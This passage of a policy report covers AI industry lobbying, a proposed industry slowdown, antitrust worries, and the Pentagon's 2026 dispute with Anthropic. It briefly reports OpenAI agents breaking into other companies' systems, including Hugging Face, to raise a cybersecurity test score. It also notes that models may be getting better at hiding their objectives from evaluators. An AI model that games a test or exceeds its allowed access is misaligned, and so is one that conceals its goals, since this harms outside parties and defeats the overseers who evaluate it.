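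The totals for Google, Microsoft and Meta also cover older issues such as advertising, privacy and social media, so they overstate what the companies spend on AI lobbying. Anthropic's figure is easier to interpret. At its early 2026 rate, it would spend about $7 million that year, not far below what a large defense contractor spends. Lockheed Martin lobbies mainly to protect its sales to the government, while Anthropic, which has little government revenue, lobbies mostly to influence rules.

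AI companies also lobby against their own suppliers. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia sales.

### Two AI funds on opposite sides

The AI industry spent far more on elections than on lobbying. A small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political funds before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with campaigns. The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter limits on political money, writes that the donors copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of spending heavily on elections to head off strict regulation.

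Those donors disagreed about how to regulate AI. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, and opposed candidates who favored stricter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supported candidates who wanted safety and transparency requirements for AI developers. The group also opposed stopping states from regulating AI unless Congress passed stronger protections.

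The split was partly commercial. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety and already did much of what such rules would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a careless rival. Investors who backed many small AI companies had more to fear from the rules.

Crypto and AI super PACs did badly in the competitive races of the midterms. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side they supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They did much better in safe seats, but as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, their candidates were always going to win there.

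White's figures combine two industries, so they can't measure how either AI fund did. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by the AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." That fairly describes its opponents' results, but it doesn't prove that Public First's own money won any races. Democrats took control of Congress, and many voters were angry about data centers, as *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes. Either the shift toward Democrats or the anger about data centers could have defeated these candidates without help from a rival fund.

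The money may have influenced politicians despite the losses. One who sees a super PAC spend millions against a colleague may avoid the subject of AI, even if the colleague wins. But AI money had become a liability for some of the candidates it was meant to help. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs were already changing their tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. Defense contractors rarely have this problem, because most voters give them little attention.

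### The labs agree to slow down

While the labs were funding opposite sides, they began to agree that AI development might need to be slowed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

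That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, though all would be better off if everyone kept it. If every lab slows down, all get more time for safety work. But a lab that secretly keeps going gains a lead, and each lab knows that the others could do the same.

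On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that the labs had to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices from inside. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
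- Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI could advance. Some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
- The United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China.

The other labs responded the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owned the lab formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed ninety minutes later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right direction that evening. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join, citing legal liability and competition, according to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026).

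American law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's lab, claiming that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The case relies on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption, and an OpenAI official's confirmation that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

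Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement, since nobody promised to delay a particular model. The weeks of private talks could be more serious, depending on what the companies discussed. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But uncertainty about the law can discourage even lawful cooperation. A proposal in Lawfare would have Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks.

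On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On November 30, Amodei (2026) published an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause in AI development and proposes five requirements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block the training or release of a dangerous model.

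OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published their own memo that day. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Brockman had helped fund a super PAC against strict AI rules, so apparently he had either changed his position or saw these limits as different from the rules he had opposed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

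David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture." He meant that the biggest companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that safety requirements are fixed costs, which large labs can absorb but makers of small custom models can't.

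Suppose audits and testing cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a startup that takes in $40 million. The startup may close or sell itself to the big lab, which could then raise its prices to recover the cost of the audits.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had made a similar point in September. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he said all his "alarm bells" go off when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. The regulations could keep newcomers out while the exemption let the existing companies stop competing with each other. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Anthropic would keep its lead if every lab slowed down equally.

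One reply is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that anyone can download and modify, since users can remove the safeguards. This is a reason to regulate small developers, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they couldn't afford to comply. A better answer is to exempt models below a certain level of ability, so that a company building a tool to sort invoices wouldn't need an audit. Amodei describes his outline as a law for frontier models, and how fair it is to smaller companies will depend on where Congress sets the threshold.

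The outline also leaves out protections that an industry trying to capture its regulator would want. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The defense contractors' campaigns, by contrast, asked for export guarantees and control over repairs, both of which would have brought them money directly.

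Anthropic has already accepted some delays. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and began waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that this wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Anthropic wants the law to require of everyone. The difference could mean that Anthropic fears losing ground if it slows down alone, or that it wants its rivals to share a burden it won't fully carry itself.

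Amodei could be sincere and right about the danger, and still propose rules that happen to help Anthropic. When Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses in 2006, the Pentagon sincerely expected fewer failed launches. It got a long run of successful launches, but paid about two-thirds more per launch than SpaceX later charged.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high. An AI cartel and a safety agreement could look alike from outside, since both would slow the release of new models. The best way to tell them apart is to see whether a lab that can safely move faster is allowed to.

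Suppose five labs agree not to release a model until it passes certain tests. Four of them need three months of extra safety work, but the fifth, a newcomer, finds a better method and passes in two weeks. If the agreement is about safety, the newcomer can release its model at once, even if it takes half of the others' customers. In a cartel, the other four would want to stop the release, perhaps by adding another test or refusing to recognize the newcomer's results.

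To apply this test, someone outside the labs has to set the standard and judge the results. The standard should be public, and any developer should be able to ask for an evaluation. The labs may need to tell each other about dangerous behavior in their models or ways to prevent it, but they don't need to discuss prices, customers or launch dates.

Regulators can also check prices. A safety agreement may delay more powerful models, but it gives labs no reason to charge more for existing ones. If prices for existing models stopped falling soon after the labs agreed to slow down, and the labs' costs hadn't risen, regulators would have good grounds to investigate.

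By this test, a government power to block models that fail safety testing looks legitimate, as long as the government allows the ones that pass. OpenAI's proposal to let labs cross a threshold once they prove their safeguards also looks legitimate. The 60- to 90-day wait is harder to judge because it would delay a careful lab as much as a careless one. In its favor, dangerous behavior may take weeks to find, and labs could still use a new model to compete for customers during the wait, because they would be barred only from using it to build the next one. A law could let independent evaluators shorten the wait for a lab with strong evidence of safety.

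The private talks of September are the hardest to defend, because nobody outside the companies could check what they had discussed. Publishing a record of such meetings, without details that would help hackers, would protect honest participants as well as customers. Meta's refusal to join makes a successful cartel less likely, since customers who disliked slower progress could switch to Meta. But it also weakens the safety agreement, because the fear of losing those customers would give the other labs a reason to speed up again.

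## What the government can do to a supplier that refuses

The labs signed September's White House accord voluntarily, but the Pentagon sometimes pressures suppliers that don't agree. Its methods range from withholding a payment to refusing all further business. It uses the mild ones constantly and the severe ones rarely, because severely penalizing an irreplaceable supplier also hurts the Pentagon.

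### Inspectors, withheld payments and canceled programs

The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency bases inspectors in the big contractors' plants, and the Navy keeps its own in shipyards. They check the work against the contract before the government accepts it. A separate agency audits the companies' costs, and the Pentagon can withhold part of its payments if a company's accounting is unreliable.

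In early 2019 the Air Force twice stopped accepting new Boeing tankers after finding loose tools and debris inside them. Deliveries resumed within weeks. The Pentagon held out longer with the F-35, refusing for about a year from July 2023 to accept new aircraft with an upgraded computer system because the software wasn't ready. Lockheed Martin wanted to be paid, but the Pentagon also needed the jets, and it began accepting them with the software still unfinished while holding back about $5 million on each, a small part of the price.

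Pentagon contracts generally let the government cancel for its own convenience. The government then pays for the work already done, plus a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit the company expected on the rest. If the company fails to deliver what it promised, the government can cancel for default and demand money back.

The Navy tried the harsher course with the A-12, a stealth attack plane that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were building late and over budget. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it in January 1991, and the Navy demanded about $1.35 billion. The companies sued, and the case lasted until 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had absorbed McDonnell Douglas, settled for about $400 million in aircraft and credits. The Navy still needed an attack plane, and in 1992, while the case was pending, it hired McDonnell Douglas to develop the Super Hornet.

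### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. A factory that makes bearings for both tractors and missiles has to fill a priority order for missile bearings first, even if the tractor maker ordered earlier. Deliberately refusing is a crime. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these orders a year, most of them routine.

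The government can more easily use the law to change the order in which a company serves its customers than to change what the company sells. Under the regulations, a supplier can generally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale. It is therefore uncertain whether the Pentagon could use such an order to get a product on terms the company has never offered, as it later threatened to do with Anthropic.

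### Limits on payouts, and government shareholdings

On January 7, 2026, Trump signed an order telling the Pentagon to identify contractors that had bought back shares or paid dividends while underperforming on contracts or investing too little in production. Each would have 15 days to propose a remedy, after which the Pentagon could enforce its contract rights or turn to the Defense Production Act. Trump also wanted new contracts to ban buybacks and dividends during periods of poor performance.

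The new contract terms are the firmer part of the order because a company agrees to them when it signs, though a sole supplier is well placed to refuse them. It is hard to judge whether the order has changed anything, because the Pentagon was also asking for many more missiles in 2026, which gave companies a separate reason to spend on factories instead of buybacks. Cutting payouts may not raise investment much either, since by the White House's figures, defense companies' investment had barely fallen as a share of revenue while their payouts grew.

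The government has also begun buying stakes in its suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines the rare earths used in magnets. In January 2026 it agreed to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business, which includes the rocket-motor maker Aerojet Rocketdyne. Such investments can pay for a factory that a company wouldn't risk building alone, which is one way to address the hold-up problem.

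As a shareholder, the Pentagon also profits when its supplier charges it more, but with 15% of the shares it would get back at most 15 cents of each extra dollar. The shareholding is a bigger worry for other makers of rocket motors, which now have to sell to a customer with a financial interest in L3Harris's success.

### Why the Pentagon rarely excludes a big contractor

The most severe penalty is exclusion from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. Agencies exclude roughly a thousand people and companies a year, mostly individuals and small firms. An agency with a compelling reason can keep buying from an excluded company.

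Barring a sole supplier from contracts is a weak threat, because both sides know that the Pentagon would lose the product. In 2024 Raytheon, the prime contractor for the Patriot air defense system, agreed to pay more than $950 million for inflating prices and bribing a Qatari official. It accepted outside monitors for three years and kept selling to the Pentagon.

In 2003 the Air Force punished Boeing for using Lockheed Martin's confidential documents. It suspended three Boeing units from new contracts for 20 months and took away about $1 billion worth of launches. It could do so because Lockheed Martin also had a rocket. After the two companies combined their launch businesses in 2006, the Air Force had no other supplier to turn to until SpaceX qualified in 2015.

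In early 2026 Anthropic was in the position of Boeing in 2003, with rivals ready to take over its work.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself chooses and attacks a target. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance with these limits in place, after an 18-month review. Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in detail in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

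In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. For example, an agency that lawfully buys location records could use AI to reconstruct the daily movements of millions of people.

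The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that a commander can't pause an operation to check a company's terms of service and that military decisions belong to officials who answer to voters. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception. But Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits inside the Pentagon's systems and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

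Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Michael wrote that the executive's question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

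### The deadline of February 27

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy products out of government systems. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would have little reason to force a company to supply a product it considered too dangerous to use.

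Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses term a few days earlier. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement respected the same two limits Anthropic had fought for. Amodei told his employees that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater." If Altman was right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had denied Anthropic, and the dispute was partly over who would interpret the limits.

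The formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. That same morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and told him they were "very close."

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under the newer one directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
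|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

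In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against nearly all of them in August. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert attacks by hostile parties, so under her reading a company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary.

She also found little evidence of danger. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later abandoned that claim, because an installed model doesn't change and Anthropic can't access it. The government then argued that Anthropic could tamper with a future version. But any software supplier could attempt that, and the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install it, so the government's only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic.

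Lin concluded that the distrust came largely from what Anthropic had said in public. Hegseth had denounced its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael's memo cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and it conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's boycott. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere, and she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

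The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key words their plain meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, which denies the user some functions. The majority thought Anthropic's intentions were probably noble but legally irrelevant.

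Katsas accepted that Anthropic has no remote switch. But the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes the behavior of each one. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and the dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure what it would do next. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also held that a chance to respond after the designation was enough. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older, narrower law.

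Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage," and so covers only deceptive and subversive acts. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she wrote that the law doesn't apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

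Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But the majority's reading covers a great deal of ordinary business. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so under that reading they all manipulate their products, including the labs that replaced Anthropic. The 2018 law requires the Pentagon to find that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority let Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude.

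The two courts also assessed the evidence of past refusals differently. Lin examined a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial version instead of the one built for the government, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that the military's version would fail in combat.

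On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. That prediction was based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

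For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for the Pentagon. But Lin's ruling blocks both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### Could the Pentagon afford to lose Anthropic?

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is the most direct evidence that Anthropic's rivals made it practical to penalize the company. He acted on it three days later, and OpenAI had an agreement by that night, so the remark was probably more than a bargaining tactic. He couldn't have done the same to Lockheed Martin over the F-35, because no other company makes it.

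But the replacement was far from complete. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude and had trouble removing it from critical systems. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Senior White House officials were soon discussing ways to work with the company, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos. The government could use rivals' models in place of Claude for ordinary work, but it was much less willing to do without a model that was ahead of the others.

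The existence of rivals also doesn't explain why the government did more than change suppliers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, so it could have dropped Claude without calling Anthropic a danger to the country. Lin inferred that officials wanted to make a public example of it. That is only worth doing if other suppliers are watching. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Some OpenAI and Google employees apparently saw this danger and supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

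### Could Anthropic survive without the government?

Government contracts brought in about 2% of Anthropic's revenue by Dubach's figures, so it could easily survive losing the Pentagon as a direct customer. Hegseth's boycott was a much greater threat because many of Anthropic's private customers also sell to the military, as do Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

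The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing that spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order of March 26 had suspended the boycott after only four weeks. The growth shows that Anthropic could withstand the narrower designation under the 2018 law, which has stayed in force. Nobody has tested whether it could survive the full penalty. Its commercial sales protected it only because a court stopped the government from targeting them.

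Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate the damage while it is suing, but it also described the risk to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned in its share prospectus that customers could delay or forgo purchases regardless of how the litigation ends. Companies list many remote dangers in such documents, so the warning doesn't show how many customers have left.

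Anthropic's ability to survive the designation may even have hurt it in court, where a company close to bankruptcy might have had a better chance. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

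### Government evaluators inside the labs

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest on standards, since it sets no binding federal safety rules.
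- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would resemble the Pentagon's resident inspectors, but their job would be harder. An inspector at a tanker plant can check the aircraft against a contract and drawings, and a wrench left inside a wing is plainly a defect. An evaluator would have no agreed specification for judging whether a model might deceive its users or help someone attack a power grid. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects its ability to measure such behavior may decline, because its models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

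The evaluators' findings would also have greater consequences than a plant inspector's, because an inspector works for the customer and can stop deliveries only to that customer, while a regulator who blocks a model's release stops sales to everyone. This would give the government real power over companies that earn little from government sales, which is the main argument for the bills if the models are as dangerous as the labs' leaders believe.

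But it would also remove the protection that Anthropic had in 2026. An official who wanted to punish a lab could slow the review of its next model instead of resorting to a legally doubtful boycott, and the delay could hurt the lab more. Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department separates it from the Pentagon's buyers, although both answer to the same president. Congress could add protection by requiring published standards, a deadline for each decision, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

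Evaluators could also become too friendly with the labs. A resident inspector spends years among a company's staff, relies on them for information and may hope to work there one day. The labs' high pay would make such a job especially tempting for an AI evaluator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors at power plants after at most seven years, and AI evaluators should probably move much sooner. Rotating evaluators among the labs would let them compare safety practices, but they would need time to learn each new lab's systems and would arrive knowing a competitor's secrets.

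Pressure to approve a model could also come from inside the government. The Pentagon accepted F-35s with unfinished software because it needed the aircraft, and military officials who fear falling behind China may want a new model just as badly.

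## Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because private customers paid for nearly everything it did. A prime contractor that refused would have risked most of its income. The labs also differ from prime contractors in how they raise money, how they deliver their product, who uses it and who controls the company. Some of these differences make a state-aligned oligopoly less likely, but several would make one more dangerous if it formed.

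### The government's share of sales

Lockheed Martin made 73% of its 2024 sales to the US government. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. The company took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), or about $67.8 billion a year at the same rate. If the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in one year, its share would have been:

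$200 million ÷ $67.8 billion = about 0.3% of revenue

Other agencies were buying Claude too. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said in a court filing that the company had expected close to $500 million in government revenue in 2026 (domain-b, *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse*). More than $150 million a year of its expected revenue was tied to the Pentagon. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and government customers would have supplied about 1% of that even without the dispute.

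Dubach's 2% figure dates from the dispute, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Its government business roughly quadrupled between December and January, but its private business then grew so much that the government's share probably fell. The Pentagon couldn't easily raise that share by spending more. Even if it had given Anthropic the entire $13.4 billion it requested for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, the government would have supplied only about a sixth of the company's revenue.

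| Company | Share of revenue from government or defense |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 73% |
| RTX (formerly Raytheon Technologies) | 55% |
| Palantir | 53.7% |
| Boeing | 35.8% |
| OpenAI | about 5% |
| Anthropic | about 1% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Lockheed Martin's covers only sales to the US government, Anthropic's is the estimate above, and the others come from Dubach, who counts all of Boeing's defense sales. But the gap between the primes and the labs is far too large for these differences to explain.

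AI labs depend less on defense revenue than the contractors did, but the importance of that difference is easy to overstate. Boeing earns nearly two-thirds of its revenue outside defense, yet it is a prime contractor with close ties to the Pentagon. A large civilian business lets a company survive the loss of government contracts, but it doesn't give the company a reason to turn them down.

The labs' private sales make them less likely to become contractors in the ordinary way, but protect them only from a customer who threatens to stop buying. An administration that wants their cooperation can still use its legal powers. During a standoff between Anthropic and the administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to the same kind of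 government order (Fortune, 2026).

### Private capital and enormous bills

The defense companies merged while the Pentagon, their main customer, was cutting its budget, whereas Anthropic's problem in 2026 was buying computing power fast enough. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). In November its initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That is about six times what the Pentagon had requested for AI and autonomous systems. The offering valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026).

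Investors now pay for equipment that AI labs could not fund from any single order, as the Pentagon did for defense contractors. As long as investors are willing to do this, a lab has little need for government support.

But the labs have also promised to spend a great deal. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. In 2025 OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

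These commitments make sense only if sales keep growing, and Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Its customers can also leave quickly. Kedrosky (2026) points out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Lockheed Martin would still have decades of F-35 maintenance work if it lost its next competition, but a lab that falls behind may lose much of its income within months.

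In 1971 the government guaranteed $250 million in loans to save Lockheed. If a leading lab couldn't pay for its data centers, its chipmakers, cloud companies and lenders would suffer too, and officials would have to decide whether to rescue it with far more money at stake. They could demand board seats or priority for military work in return. Anthropic isn't close to needing a rescue, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Private capital makes a state-aligned oligopoly less likely while the boom lasts, but a crash could create one much faster than Pentagon contracts would.

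The labs also depend on a few private suppliers, which is unusual for a prime contractor. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, so a government with little direct leverage over a lab may be able to pressure it through the company that runs the lab's computers. Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic would have worked partly this way.

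### Delivered aircraft and rented models

Once the Air Force has accepted an F-35, Lockheed Martin can't change how it flies unless the Air Force installs the change. But most customers use an AI model over the internet, and the model runs on computers that the lab or a cloud company controls, so the lab can alter its answers overnight, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

The Pentagon's classified networks are an exception. Anthropic told the appeals court in April 2026 that it has no "kill switch" for a model installed there, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A model on these networks is therefore closer to a delivered aircraft than the word "rented" suggests.

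An installed model ages much faster than an aircraft. The F-35 design that won in 2001 is still the country's main new fighter. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (the pen name of a former frontier lab engineer) expects a model to fall behind the leaders within about three months and possibly behind what hobbyists can run at home within a year. The Pentagon will therefore want each new version for its most demanding work, and the lab decides how that version behaves. An AI lab's strength comes from this constant need for replacement, whereas a prime contractor's comes from a machine that lasts for decades.

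This arrangement ties the government to the labs more closely than a single purchase would, although competition weakens the tie. The greater danger is outside the classified networks. If a tax office, a hospital and a newspaper all rent the same model, one company can change how the model treats a subject for all of them on the same day, possibly without any of them noticing.

### A product that the public uses

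More than a billion people now use AI, while most people will never use a Lockheed Martin product. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Google's Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

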